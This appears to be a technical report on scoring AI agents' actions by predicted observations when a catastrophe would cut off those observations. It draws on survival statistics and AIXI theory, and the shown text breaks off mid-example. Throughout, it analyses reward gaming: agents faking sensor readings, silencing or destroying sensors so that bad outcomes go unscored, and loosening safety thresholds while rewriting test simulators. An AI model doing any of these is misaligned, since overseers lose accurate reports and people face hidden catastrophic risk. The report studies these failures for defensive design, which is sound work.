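# Judging actions by predicted observations when a catastrophe would end the observations

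## How predicted observations are turned into a reward, and what happens when none arrive

Outcome-based oversight means supervising an automated agent by its results. An evaluator scores each action by what people observe after it or, where trying the action first would be slow or dangerous, by what a model predicts they would observe. The evaluator need not understand the action. But some actions end the observations this method needs. An explosion at a chemical plant, for example, may destroy the cameras and the control room. The evaluator then receives no bad result, so someone must decide beforehand what score a missing result gets. A careless decision can make a disaster score higher than a modest success. Hardly anyone has written about this decision as a subject of its own. The nearest published results come from the statistics of missing data and the mathematical theory of idealised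 agents.

### From an action to a score

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe the whole procedure with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, whose many sensors and actuators guard a diamond. Its control system works like this:

1. A search procedure proposes a sequence of actuator commands.
2. A learned predictor takes the camera footage so far, together with the proposed commands, and forecasts what the camera will show.
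3. A person judges how good the forecast footage looks. Since people are slow, a second model learns to predict their judgements.
4. The system carries out the sequence whose forecast gets the best judgement.

Many of the command sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, but anyone can look at a picture and see whether there is a diamond on the pedestal.

*TrAct* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) chooses a real robot arm's movements in much the same way. The system proposes 16 candidate movements (20 in simulation), generates a short video of each one's result, uses a reward model to rate the progress in each video from 0 to 50, and executes the highest-rated one. On physical tasks it succeeded 76% of the time, against 49% for a strong existing policy. Looking ahead accounted for only part of the gain in simulation, where retraining the policy raised success from 27% to 44% and adding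 selection raised it to 55%. Cao and colleagues also cite a finding that video models driven by raw robot commands often show the task succeeding even when a command is mistaken, which should worry anyone who relies on such forecasts.

The SmartVault and the robot arm use the score only to select an action, but a score can also train the agent. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained shopping chatbots on ratings from a simulated customer. When the customer rated the conversation as soon as it ended, satisfaction rose during training while the true utility of the purchases, which depends on whether the product met the requirement and on its price, fell below zero. When the customer rated it after seeing a language model's simulation of how the purchase turned out, both rose. Flaws in the score matter more in training, because they give the agent a standing tendency towards whatever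 they reward, rather than causing one bad choice each time the score is used.

The alternative is to judge the action itself. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Ought, a group that was working on AI for literature review, compares two ways to build a business adviser. One is to optimise it for decisions that look good in hindsight, and the other is to have it imitate decisions that look good in foresight to a well-equipped supervisor. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, call objectives that rely on hindsight consequentialist and those that evaluate actions directly deontological. The main reason they give for wanting a consequentialist objective is that a designer could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to do it. Similarly, in 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players took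 for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training agents on an overseer's advance approval, but concede that this would make such a move difficult, if not impossible, to find. Ought nevertheless prefers foresight, because outcome data for plans that take decades are hard or impossible to get, and because a capable enough system will eventually compromise its sensors if that is the easier way to a high evaluation.

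### True value, report and arrival

*U* is the true value of what happened, from 0 for a disaster to 1 for the best result. A *report* is the set of observations that reach the evaluator, who turns them into a score *M* between 0 and 1. *O* is 1 if a report arrives and 0 if none does.

The evaluator wants to reward *U* but cannot. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states formally that a training objective cannot depend directly on variables that the developers do not observe. Its example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from a station that records temperature, rain and wind but has no instrument for sunshine. Sunshine affects the readings, so it can affect the reward indirectly, but no one can check an answer about it against the truth. Here *U* corresponds to the sunshine and *M* to the readings.

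Every measurement can be good even when the outcome is bad, which Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) call a fake positive in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They wrote thousands of small programs in which a robber and a protector act on a software "vault" containing a diamond, after which several print statements check whether the diamond is still there. In some programs the diamond is gone, but the function that turns the vault into text now always outputs the word "Diamond".

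*O* is harder to determine in practice than it looks. Friedl and colleagues imagine that the weather station's wind gauge jams and from then on always shows "no wind". Its reports keep arriving, so *O* is still 1 and the error is in *M*. Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment that centres on the same confusion. In a small grid world, an agent earns a point for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in. An agent that plans far enough ahead pushes a block in front of the camera and then scores twice. The program treats a blocked camera as if it showed an empty hole, so it has an implicit rule for missing observations.

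A *missing-report rule* makes that choice explicit: it fixes the score for the cases in which no report arrives. Write *r* for that score. The predicted score of an action *a* is then

score(*a*) = P(*O* = 1 | *a*) × E[*M* | *O* = 1, *a*] + P(*O* = 0 | *a*) × *r*

where P is a probability and E an average, both taken from the predictor. A good predictor of observations supplies everything in this line except *r*. The designer may make *r* a constant, or let it vary with the action or with whatever the sensors recorded before they went quiet. What the designer wants is for the score to rank actions as their average *U* would.

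How hard it is to score an action when no observations arrive depends on why they are missing. If only the agent is lost, as when a robot drives off a quay, people can still watch through the cameras on the quay, so the evaluator receives an accurate report of the bad outcome. Only a scheme that scores the robot's own sensor stream has nothing to score. If the sensors burn and the evaluators survive, the record has a gap, but someone can still go and look, late and at some expense.

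If a catastrophe kills the evaluators, its effect on the reward depends on when the judging takes place. In the SmartVault example, a person alive today judges the predicted footage and can give a low score to footage of an empty city. Christiano and colleagues also discuss asking the AI to predict how happy future people will be with a plan, since those people will understand the events better. If the plan leaves no one alive, nobody would be there to answer. To keep an AI from manipulating future people into being pleased, Christiano and colleagues suggest that the humans who evaluate one possible future should live in a different one. This would also leave someone to judge a future that has no people.

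Finally, the link alone can fail, for example when a cable breaks or a disk fills up. The world, the sensors and the evaluators are unaffected, and the recording may even turn up the next morning.

### Four plans and three tests

Four invented plans are enough to expose most of what a missing-report rule can get wrong.

| Plan | What happens | Chance that a report arrives | Value shown when one arrives (*M*) | True average (*U*) |
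|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | A result worth 0.7, always reported truly | 100% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Gamble | In 60% of cases a result worth 0.9, reported truly; in 40% a disaster worth 0 that destroys the sensors | 60% | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Outage | A result always worth 0.8; a harmless fault loses half the reports | 50% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fake | A disaster worth 0, with the sensors made to show 1 | 100% | 1 | 0 |

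Gamble's true average is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.54, so the right order is Outage, Careful, Gamble, Fake. Averaging only the reports that arrive gives the order Fake, Gamble, Outage, Careful, which puts the worst plan first.

Outage goes silent more often than Gamble, so a rule that penalizes all silence equally would penalize Outage more, even though it is the better plan. The reports don't show which silences are harmless. If a power cut had caused Gamble's missing reports, and the unseen results had also been worth 0.9, the reports that arrived would be the same, but the plan's true average would be 0.9. Statisticians use the term *informative censoring* when the loss of observations is related to the unseen outcome, as it is in Gamble but not in Outage.

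Each rule faces three tests, with Careful as the yardstick because its score is 0.7 whatever the value of *r*:

- Does it pay to lose bad reports? It does if Gamble scores higher than Careful.
- Does the rule punish harmless losses? It does if Outage scores below its true 0.8, and the punishment changes the choice once Outage falls below Careful's 0.7.
- Does it pay to fake reports? It does if Fake scores higher than Careful.

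Fake always delivers a report, so *r* never enters its score. As long as the evaluator treats *M* as accurate, Fake scores 1 no matter how missing reports are filled in. Only a scheme that examines what produced the report could pass the third test.

### When a fixed objective leads to catastrophe

The most general recent result on scoring by outcomes, from Marklund and colleagues in March 2026, does not single out missing reports. They ask how much a designer must tell a very capable agent about what people want before the agent can safely optimise for it. The designer's true reward, *r\**, gives every outcome a number between −1 and 1. The agent receives only a proxy, *r̂*, learns how its environment works, and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

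Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two reference values. The "contemporary value" *V*₀ is the highest expected true reward from a policy chosen without knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. Their example is a humanoid robot with an untrained network, which falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The "primordial value" *V̄* is the highest true reward one can expect when a fully capable agent maximises a reward function that carries no information about those wishes. They take it to be close to zero, since such an agent would rearrange the world towards arbitrary ends. They count performance below a safety threshold *V*† as catastrophic. This threshold can lie anywhere from *V̄* + σ̄/2 to *V*₀, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case.

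Their main theorem is a lower bound. For the agent to reach the threshold, the proxy must carry at least this much information about the true reward:

I(*r\**; *r̂*) ≥ (1/*p*) × D(*V*† ‖ *V̄* + σ̄/2)

Here *p* is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, meaning the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent aiming for that outcome brings it about. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are, and it grows without limit as *V̄* + σ̄/2 approaches zero. The factor 1/*p* arises because any one good outcome may be out of reach, so the designer has to supply roughly 1/*p* fallbacks before one turns out to be reachable.

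The assumptions are strong. The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about the environment, and the agent then knows the environment and maximises the proxy exactly. Whether an outcome is attainable is unrelated to how good it is. The most artificial assumption is that the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of a nearly identical one. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by letting groups of similar outcomes share a reward, and the bound keeps its form, with *p* now the attainability of a group.

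For a threshold of 0.5, *V̄* + σ̄/2 = 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, the bound requires a proxy of about 2.3 million bits. That is under 300 kilobytes, which any designer could supply. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure by supposing that a single outcome may take terabytes to specify and that the designer needs millions or billions of fallbacks. But in their simplified example, D depends on how rare safe outcomes are. The length of a full description matters only if safe outcomes are so rare that picking one out takes about as many bits as writing it down. The theorem holds under its assumptions, but nobody has measured that rarity, so calling the requirement "prohibitive" relies on a guess.

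A third theorem suggests limiting optimisation as a remedy. However few bits the designer conveys, optimising some proxy to some limited degree does better than *V*₀, provided the best uninformed policies differ in how good they actually are. Continuing to learn what people want while the agent operates may also help, but the theorems cover only objectives fixed in advance.

Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent whose outcomes are trajectories of future observations, such as prompts, incoming data and logs. The agent manages an energy grid's software and is rewarded for few outages and passed simulation tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and rewrites the simulator, which creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. If outcomes are only observations, this example can't distinguish *U* from *M*. The true reward is a function of the outcome,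 so two identical logs must have the same true reward. Yet an empty log is worth 0 under Gamble and 0.8 under Outage, and Fake's log could be identical to that of a genuine success. *U* and *M* can be distinguished if "outcome" means the state of the world, including the sensors. A missing-report rule is then the part of *r̂* that covers outcomes which leave no record. The bound applies in the same way to every rule that is fixed in advance and depends only on the outcome, so it doesn't help in choosing between a rule that ranks Gamble above Careful and one that does not.

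## When missing data carry information about what was missed

Medical researchers often have to compare treatments without learning how some of the patients fared, because those patients moved away, quit the trial or died of something unrelated. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long events take to happen, has methods for this. Most of its concepts also apply to an evaluator waiting for a report on an agent's action.

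### Ways to lose an outcome

*Censoring* means losing track of a case before learning its outcome, even though the outcome exists. If a patient in a cancer trial moves abroad in the fifth month, the patient will still die at some point, but the researchers never learn the date. Similarly, the outcome of an agent's action is censored if the action runs to completion while the link to the evaluator is down.

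Censoring is *independent*, as in Outage, if the cases that disappear have the same prospects as cases with a similar record that stay. For example, when a medical trial closes on a date fixed in advance, researchers stop observing every living patient, healthy or not. Censoring is *informative*, as in Gamble, if disappearing is related to the unseen outcome even after allowing for what the record contains. For example, some patients stop coming to the clinic because they feel themselves getting worse.

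Survival analysts have about a dozen overlapping terms for these situations. Fang and Jin (2025), in *Estimand framework and intercurrent events handling for clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes*, treat censoring as a kind of missing data and reduce the list to three: censoring completely at random, censoring at random given the recorded history, and censoring not at random. Only the third is informative in the sense used here.

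Under the definition, censoring is independent only if its occurrence leaves the course of everything else unchanged. *Causal invariance and identifiability for interventions in multi-state models* (2026) concludes that analysts shouldn't count death or a switch of treatment as censoring, because these events probably change the patient's future. It recommends modelling them as states that a patient can enter. By the same reasoning, an explosion in a control room is something that happens to the plant, and an evaluator who logs it as "no data" has misclassified it.

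A *competing event* makes the event of interest impossible. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a man with prostate cancer who dies of cardiovascular disease and so can never die of the cancer. For an agent whose score depends on whether a factory has an accident this year, closing the factory in March is a competing event. The answer depends on how researchers handle such events. If they simply count prostate-cancer deaths, a drug that causes fatal heart attacks will reduce the count. If they treat the heart deaths as censoring, they estimate the risk in an imaginary world where nobody dies of heart disease. Young and colleagues also describe a common alternative, changing the outcome to death from any cause, which leaves no competing event.

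In *truncation by death*, the later outcome doesn't exist, whereas a censored outcome exists but isn't observed. A patient who dies in the sixth month has no quality of life in the twelfth. The same disaster can cause censoring or truncation, depending on what the evaluator set out to measure. Gamble's disaster has a true value *U* of 0 even if nobody survives to record it, so *U* is censored. A score defined as the operators' satisfaction with the plan a year later would be truncated if the disaster killed them.

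### What happens when the sickest patients leave

The standard way to estimate survival from incomplete records is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. In each period the researchers take the patients still under observation, work out what share of them survive the period, and multiply the shares together:

S(*t*) = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × … × (1 − *d*ₜ/*n*ₜ)

Here *n* is the number of patients under observation during a period, and *d* is the number of them who die in it. Once patients leave, *n* no longer includes them. This amounts to assuming that they would have fared like the patients who stayed.

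In an invented trial with 20 patients, four die in each of three months, so eight (40%) survive. Suppose four patients leave the trial at the end of the first month. Each cell gives the deaths the researchers see and the resulting estimate of survival so far.

| | Nobody leaves | Four typical patients leave | The four sickest leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 4 of 20 die: 80% | 4 of 20 die: 80% | 4 of 20 die: 80% |
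| Month 2 | 4 of 16 die: 60% | 3 of 12 die: 60% | 0 of 12 die: 80% |
| Month 3 | 4 of 12 die: 40% | 3 of 9 die: 40% | 4 of 12 die: 53% |

Losing four typical patients (one who would have died in the second month, one in the third, and two survivors) makes the trial smaller but leaves the survival estimate correct. Losing the four who were about to die raises it to 53%, and losing four eventual survivors lowers it to 27%. So a treatment that makes the sickest patients too ill to attend the clinic looks better than one that leaves them well enough to attend, even if the same number die.

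### Why the records cannot settle it

Tsiatis (1975) proved in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* that the researchers can't tell from their records which column they are in. Tsiatis imagined an animal exposed to several risks of death, with a potential date of death from each. Researchers see only the earliest date and which risk caused it. Whatever pattern of first events they observe, some model in which the dates are independent of each other reproduces it exactly. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes perfect knowledge of the pattern. The result also covers censoring, since leaving a trial can be treated as one of the risks.

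The proof builds the independent model. Let *Q*ⱼ(*t*) be the probability that a subject survives to time *t* and later fails from cause *j*. The rate of failure from cause *j* among subjects still under observation is then

*r*ⱼ(*t*) = −*Q*ⱼ′(*t*) / (*Q*₁(*t*) + *Q*₂(*t*) + …)

If each cause has its own independent random clock running at this rate, the clocks together produce exactly the first events that the researchers saw, because the rates came only from those events. Nobody ever sees the second date, so the records don't constrain how the two dates are related. The last column of the table is an example. A trial in which typical patients left and 53% of all patients really survived would produce the same records.

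The error can be large. In Tsiatis's example, the chance of outliving both potential dates *t*₁ and *t*₂ is exp(−0.1*t*₁ − 0.2*t*₂ − 0.02*t*₁*t*₂). If the first cause were the only one, 37% of subjects would survive to age 10, but an analyst who assumes independence would estimate 14%, even with perfect data. Tsiatis also warned researchers against treating a good fit as evidence of independence, since an independent model always fits.

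Analysts need additional information or assumptions to get a better answer. Heckman and Honoré (1989) showed in *The identifiability of the competing risks model* that recorded characteristics of the subjects can overturn the result if they affect survival in one of two standard mathematical forms. *Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models* (2025) assumes nothing about the dependence and gives only a range of values. Likewise, an evaluator has to know what breaks the cameras to tell Gamble from a harmless power cut.

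### Deciding what to measure

Drug regulators ask researchers to define the exact quantity a trial is meant to measure, called the *estimand*, before they choose a method of analysis. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on technical standards, set out the procedure in its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), usually known as E9(R1). An *intercurrent event* is something that happens after treatment starts and affects what the later measurements mean, or whether they exist. ICH lists five strategies for such events. The right-hand column gives a counterpart to each for a missing report.

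| Strategy | What the researchers use | Counterpart for an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | The actual later value, whether or not the event occurred | Find out what really happened, with or without the sensors |
| Hypothetical | The value the patient would have had in a stated scenario without the event | Estimate what the sensors would have shown had they kept working |
| Composite variable | An outcome that includes the event, such as counting a death as a failure | Give the loss of the report a score of its own |
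| While on treatment | The values up to the event | Score the readings up to the moment they stop |
| Principal stratum | Only patients in whom the event would, or would not, occur | Compare two actions only where a report would arrive under either |

The treatment-policy strategy is the closest to what an evaluator wants, but ICH states that researchers generally cannot use it for terminal events, because the later values do not exist. It adds that they generally should not regard measurements after a death as missing data. For deaths, ICH leans towards the composite strategy, because if a treatment saves lives, it would be inappropriate to summarise its effect only by an average among the survivors. The choice of strategy changes the data themselves. For example, one of Fang and Jin's six hypothetical patients in a cancer trial dies of another cause in the fifth month, and the composite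 strategy counts that death as an event in month five. Fang and Jin also propose a sixth strategy, which keeps the competing death as a separate kind of event.

ICH treats withdrawal from a study as a missing-data problem to be handled in the analysis, not as an intercurrent event. But it advises researchers to record why patients left, since "loss to follow-up" may mean that a patient gave up on a drug that wasn't working. Evaluators could likewise record why a sensor went silent. An entry such as "power cut at the substation, 14:02" provides the outside knowledge that Tsiatis's result requires, as long as the agent can't write the entry itself.

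### Weighting the reports that arrive

Suppose that the evaluator wants the average outcome over all cases, and that the sensors always deliver some early reading *L*, such as the pressure in a tank, before they may go quiet. *Inverse-probability weighting* then scores an action as

score(*a*) = E[*O* × *M* / P(*O* = 1 | *a*, *L*)]

A case that had a one-in-five chance of reporting counts five times if it reports, once for itself and four times for similar cases that didn't. Since the early reading is available for every case, the evaluator can estimate the chance of reporting by counting how many cases with a similar early reading reported.

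Among cases with the same action and the same early reading, a share P(*O* = 1 | *a*, *L*) report. The formula divides by that share, which cancels it and leaves the average *M* of the cases that report. It then averages these figures over all the early readings, weighted by how often each reading actually occurs. The result is the true average outcome if the reports are accurate and two further assumptions hold. *Positivity* requires every kind of case to have some chance of reporting. *No further dependence* requires that, among cases with the same action and the same early reading, whether a case reports is unrelated to its outcome.

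A variant of Gamble shows what the method can do. Pressure is low in 50 of 100 runs, and all 50 report a value of 1.0. Pressure is high in the other 50, of which 10 report a value of 0.1 and 40 report nothing. As in the original plan, 60% of runs report a value.

- Averaging the reports alone gives (50 × 1.0 + 10 × 0.1) / 60 = 0.85.
- Weighting gives (50 × 1.0 + 10 × 0.1 × 5) / 100 = 0.55.
- The truth is 0.55 if the 40 silent runs resemble the high-pressure runs that reported, and 0.51 if they were disasters worth 0.

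Averaging the reports ranks this plan above Careful, which scores 0.7. Weighting them ranks it below Careful, which is the correct order. The assumption of no further dependence is false if the silent runs were disasters, but the resulting error is only 0.04 and doesn't change the choice. For the plan to match Careful, the silent runs would have to be worth 0.475 on average, nearly five times as much as the high-pressure runs that did report.

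Nobody can check that assumption from the records, for the reason Tsiatis gave, and it often looks doubtful in practice. *An Auditable Policy-Simulation Framework for Student Dropout in Intervention-Free Data* (2026) uses these weights on records from the Open University. Follow-up for students with no recorded dropout ends in the last week they appeared on the learning platform, and the timing of that week may be related to whether they were about to drop out. The paper says that the assumption is likely violated and that its correction is approximate.

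The method fails completely in the original Gamble, which has no early reading. The chance of a report is 0.6 for every run, so the score is 0.6 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.9, the same as the survivors-only average. Runs that end in disaster never produce a report, so every report that arrives is good, and all get the same extra weight. Outage gets its true value (0.5 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.8), so the method doesn't lower a plan's score for harmless losses of data. But it ranks Gamble first among the honest plans, and Fake still scores 1.

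A better early warning makes one assumption more plausible and the other less so. Suppose that some reading *L* identified every disaster in advance. Once *L* was known, whether a report was missing would no longer depend on the outcome. But positivity would fail, because cases with the warning would never report, and the formula would call for dividing zero by zero. A program that just adds up the reports it has would skip those cases and return 0.6 × 0.9 / 1 = 0.54, which is correct only because a disaster happens to be worth 0 on this scale. If a disaster were worth 0.2, the true value would be 0.62 and the program would still return 0.54. The better the early reading separates disasters from other cases, the closer to zero the chance of a report gets in the cases with the warning.

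When positivity only barely holds, an accurate estimate can require a very large number of runs. If one disaster in a thousand were reported, the weighted average would be right in the long run, but 100 runs of Gamble contain about 40 disasters, and there is a 96% chance that none of them would be reported. *Information Limits of Multistage Inventory Control* (2026) proves a version of this for a shop that sees its sales but not the demand it failed to meet. In the family of cases used in the proof, only a fraction *r* of the logged decisions reveals anything about the unknown demand, and the number of observations needed for a nearly optimal policy grows at least in proportion to 1/*r*.

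### Learning from censored records

The weights also work inside a learning algorithm. Q-learning estimates how much reward will follow from each action in each situation, and then picks the action with the highest estimate. Goldberg and Kosorok (2012), in *Q-learning with Censored Data*, adapted it to cancer care, where a patient may receive one, two or three lines of treatment and the reward is time alive. Their algorithm works backwards from the last treatment. At each stage it fits the estimates by minimising a squared error, and it multiplies each patient's error by

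δ / Ŝ(*t*)

where δ is 1 if the patient was still under observation at the end of the stage and 0 otherwise, and Ŝ(*t*) is the estimated chance of being under observation for that long. They get Ŝ from a Kaplan–Meier estimate with the roles swapped, so that leaving the study is the event and death is what cuts the observation short. With enough data, and if the true values lie within the class of functions the algorithm can fit, the learned policy gives an expected survival time as long as the best policy's, up to the time limit of the study.

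Goldberg and Kosorok assume that censoring is independent of both the patient's characteristics and the time of death, and that some patients remain under observation until the time limit. Their problem also differs from the one in Gamble because the researchers observe deaths, which is the information Gamble removes. A patient who dies enters a known final state with no further reward, and the algorithm learns to avoid treatments that lead there. *Counterfactual Survival Q-learning via Buckley-James Boosting* (2025) fills in the censored survival times with estimates instead of weighting the complete ones, but it must also learn those estimates from patients whose deaths are on record.

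Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, measured how informative dropout affects estimates of a policy's value from old records. They proved that using only the observed steps gives a consistent estimate when recorded history fully explains the dropout, and that the estimate can be biased when it doesn't. In their simulation, cases with higher rewards were more likely to drop out. With 500 cases, the average error was −0.03 when dropout depended on the previous, recorded reward, and −0.60 when it depended on the unseen one. Increasing the number of cases to 1,000 reduced how often the nominal 95% confidence interval contained the true value from 90% to 82%, because the interval narrowed around a biased estimate. Weighting reduced the size of the average error to about 0.02 or less.

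Their weights depend on the unseen outcome itself, so estimating them requires a *shadow variable*, a recorded quantity that is related to the outcome but has no further influence on whether the outcome gets recorded. For patients with sepsis, whose records often stop when they leave intensive care early, Wang and colleagues used an earlier consciousness score. They took 4,490 complete records, deleted the later parts by a known rule, and estimated the value of four treatment policies. Estimates from the remaining data alone were too low by 0.57 to 0.72, on true values of 1.08 to 2.37, and weighting removed most of this error. The true values and both sets of estimates ranked the policies in the same order, since a bias that affects every option about equally doesn't change the choice. Gamble's bias does change it, because Careful has no missing reports and so no bias.

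Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, use later observations as the shadow variable. A patient who feels worse may skip a quality-of-life questionnaire, but the next laboratory results still go into the record. Wei and colleagues look for a function of those later observations whose average, for any given reward, equals that reward. Suppose a distant camera shows smoke after 90% of disasters and after 10% of good results. Scoring smoke as −0.1125 and clear sky as 1.0125 gives an average of 0 after a disaster and 0.9 after a good result. The average over all runs of Gamble is then the true value, 0.54, and calculating it doesn't require knowing which runs were disasters.

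To find those two numbers, however, the learner must know how often smoke follows a disaster, and it learns this from disasters whose rewards were observed. Wei and colleagues therefore assume that every reward, including the worst, has some chance of being observed (positivity), and that the record continues after a reward goes missing. Gamble violates positivity, and if the disaster also destroys the distant camera, there is no later record either.

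### When the system's own decisions hide the outcome

Missing data are more dangerous in a search over many possible actions than in a drug trial. Patients don't leave a trial to make the drug look good, but a search picks whichever action scores highest, so errors that raise an action's score make it more likely to be picked. If some actions prevent their bad results from being observed, the search will tend to find those actions.

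Several papers from 2026 study censoring that comes from a decision maker's own choices. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) deals with cases such as bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if the judge grants bail, and the judge may have noticed things that aren't in the file. To get a single estimate, the paper has to assume both no further dependence and a strict form of positivity. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar gap in maintaining the file of standing instructions that a language-model agent reads at the start of each session. The transcripts show what the loaded instructions did, but not what the instructions the curator left out would have done.

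Chen, Huang and Liu (2026), in *Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring*, show how such a gap can cause more data to go missing. A cloud provider predicts demand and reserves that much computing capacity. If demand turns out higher, the provider sees only that capacity ran out. Chen and colleagues prove that a learner that mixes old, complete records with new records from days when capacity sufficed will aim below average demand, even if it starts at exactly the right level. Suppose demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and old and new records get equal weight. A provider that starts with a capacity of 0.5 records new demand averaging 0.25, so it cuts capacity to 0.375. It then cuts to about 0.34, and capacity eventually settles at one third, which demand exceeds on two days out of three.

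The remedy is to score the days when capacity ran out instead of skipping them. The system estimates how far demand probably exceeded capacity, applies a penalty for the shortfall, and increases the penalty the longer the run of shortages lasts. In this report's notation, this is a missing-report rule in which *r* depends on the action and the recent history. In simulations on three sets of usage records from Alibaba, removing this score while keeping the rest of the system raised the average error by 55% to 115%.

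The remedy depends on knowing what the missing data imply. When capacity runs out, demand was certainly higher than capacity, so reserving more is a step in the right direction. In *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (2026), the searcher's best offer so far determines which results appear in full and which only roughly. The searcher knows this rule, so it can also draw the correct inference from a rough result. An evaluator who knows only that a report failed to arrive has no such rule for inferring what was missed.

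## Scoring only the cases that report back

The simplest missing-report rule leaves the missing cases out and averages the rest:

score(*a*) = E[*M* | *O* = 1, *a*]

Scoring only the cases that report back is the same as setting *r*, the score for a missing report, to the average score of the reports that arrived. Like the Kaplan–Meier estimate, this rule assumes that the missing cases fared like the rest, which is reasonable for Outage but not for Gamble.

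### How large the error is

Suppose that every report is honest, so that *M* = *U* whenever one arrives. The covariance of *U* and *O* measures whether good outcomes and arriving reports tend to go together. For a given action it is

Cov(*U*, *O*) = E[*U* × *O*] − E[*U*] × P(*O* = 1)

Because *O* is either 1 or 0, E[*U* × *O*] equals P(*O* = 1) × E[*U* | *O* = 1]. Putting that in and dividing by P(*O* = 1) gives

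E[*U* | *O* = 1] = E[*U*] + Cov(*U*, *O*) / P(*O* = 1)

The average of the reports is too high whenever reports are more likely to arrive after good outcomes than after bad ones. For Gamble, E[*U*] and E[*U* × *O*] are both 0.54, since the disasters add nothing to either. The covariance is 0.54 − 0.54 × 0.6 = 0.216, and the score is 0.54 + 0.216/0.6 = 0.9.

The excess of 0.36 also equals the share of missing cases times the gap between reported and unreported outcomes, 0.4 × (0.9 − 0). If the reports are dishonest, the score contains a further error, E[*M* − *U* | *O* = 1], the average amount by which the arriving reports overstate the truth. Adding the pieces gives the score of each plan:

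| Plan | True average | Error from missing reports | Error in the reports | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Gamble | 0.54 | +0.36 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Outage | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Fake | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |

The rule does very well on one of the three tests, giving Outage exactly its true value because Outage's faults are unrelated to its results. But it rewards losing bad reports, which is why Gamble scores higher than Careful, and it also rewards faking reports.

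The chance of a disaster has no effect on Gamble's score unless that chance is 100%. If it rose from 40% to 99%, the true average would fall to 0.009, but the score would still be 0.9. At 100%, there would be no reports, so the score would be undefined (zero divided by zero).

### Any below-average result is worth losing

Disasters are only the extreme case. Suppose that reports arrive in a share *p* of all cases and average *m*. A change of plan then silences a group of cases that makes up a share *q* of the total, smaller than *p*, and whose reports averaged *g*. The change in the score is

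(*pm* − *qg*) / (*p* − *q*) − *m* = *q*(*m* − *g*) / (*p* − *q*)

which is positive exactly when *g* is below *m*. If half of a plan's results are worth 1 and half are worth 0.8, the plan scores 0.9, and hiding the perfectly decent 0.8s raises it to 1.

Each lost result also raises the average, so results that were above it may now fall below it and become worth losing too. This continues until only the best results are still reported. A plan that succeeds perfectly once in a million attempts and wrecks its sensors in all the others scores 1, the same as Fake.

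The incentive gets stronger as reports get scarcer, because *p* − *q* is in the denominator. If reports average 0.5, silencing a group worth 0 that makes up a tenth of all cases raises the score by about 0.06 when every case used to report, and by 0.5 when only a fifth did.

### Forecasts that assume survival

A designer can adopt this rule without intending to. The SmartVault's predictor, for example, might assign a probability to each possible next camera image. If those probabilities sum to 1, none is left for the possibility that no image arrives. Many neural networks end with a step that forces the sum to be 1. The training data can also leave out this possibility, because each example pairs commands with the footage that followed them, so a run without footage produces no example.

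Such a predictor forecasts the good result for Gamble with certainty, and the evaluator gives Gamble a score of 0.9. The scoring formula still has a term for missing reports, but the predictor always sets P(*O* = 0 | *a*) to zero, so even a severe penalty for a missing report would never apply.

The theory of universal agents contains an exact version of this mistake. AIXI is an idealised agent, impossible to run on a real computer, that can learn any computable environment by weighing all the programs that might be generating its observations. Some of those programs never produce another observation, and no general procedure can identify them all. AIXI's probabilities for the next observation can therefore sum to less than 1, which makes its prediction rule a *semimeasure*. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the shortfall,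 or *semimeasure loss*, as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, meaning that it makes no more observations and takes no more actions.

Solomonoff *normalisation* removes the shortfall. If *ν*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that observation *y* follows the history *x*, the normalised probability is

*ν*norm(*y* | *x*) = *ν*(*y* | *x*) / Σ*z* *ν*(*z* | *x*)

where the sum runs over every possible next observation *z*. For Gamble, the semimeasure gives the good report a probability of 0.6 and leaves 0.4 unassigned. The denominator is then 0.6, the good report gets a probability of 1, and the expected score goes from 0.54 to 0.9. The denominator is just P(*O* = 1), so for a single observation normalising and averaging the survivors are the same operation. Martin and colleagues call an environment "safe" if the chance of death is zero after every history. By that definition, normalising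 makes any environment safe, however dangerous it really is.

Normalisation can do even worse than averaging the survivors when there are several observations. Suppose a first reading is equally likely to be A or B. After A, a second reading worth 0.5 always arrives. After B, a second reading worth 1 arrives 10% of the time, and a disaster worth 0 ends the record the other 90% of the time.

- The true average is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.30.
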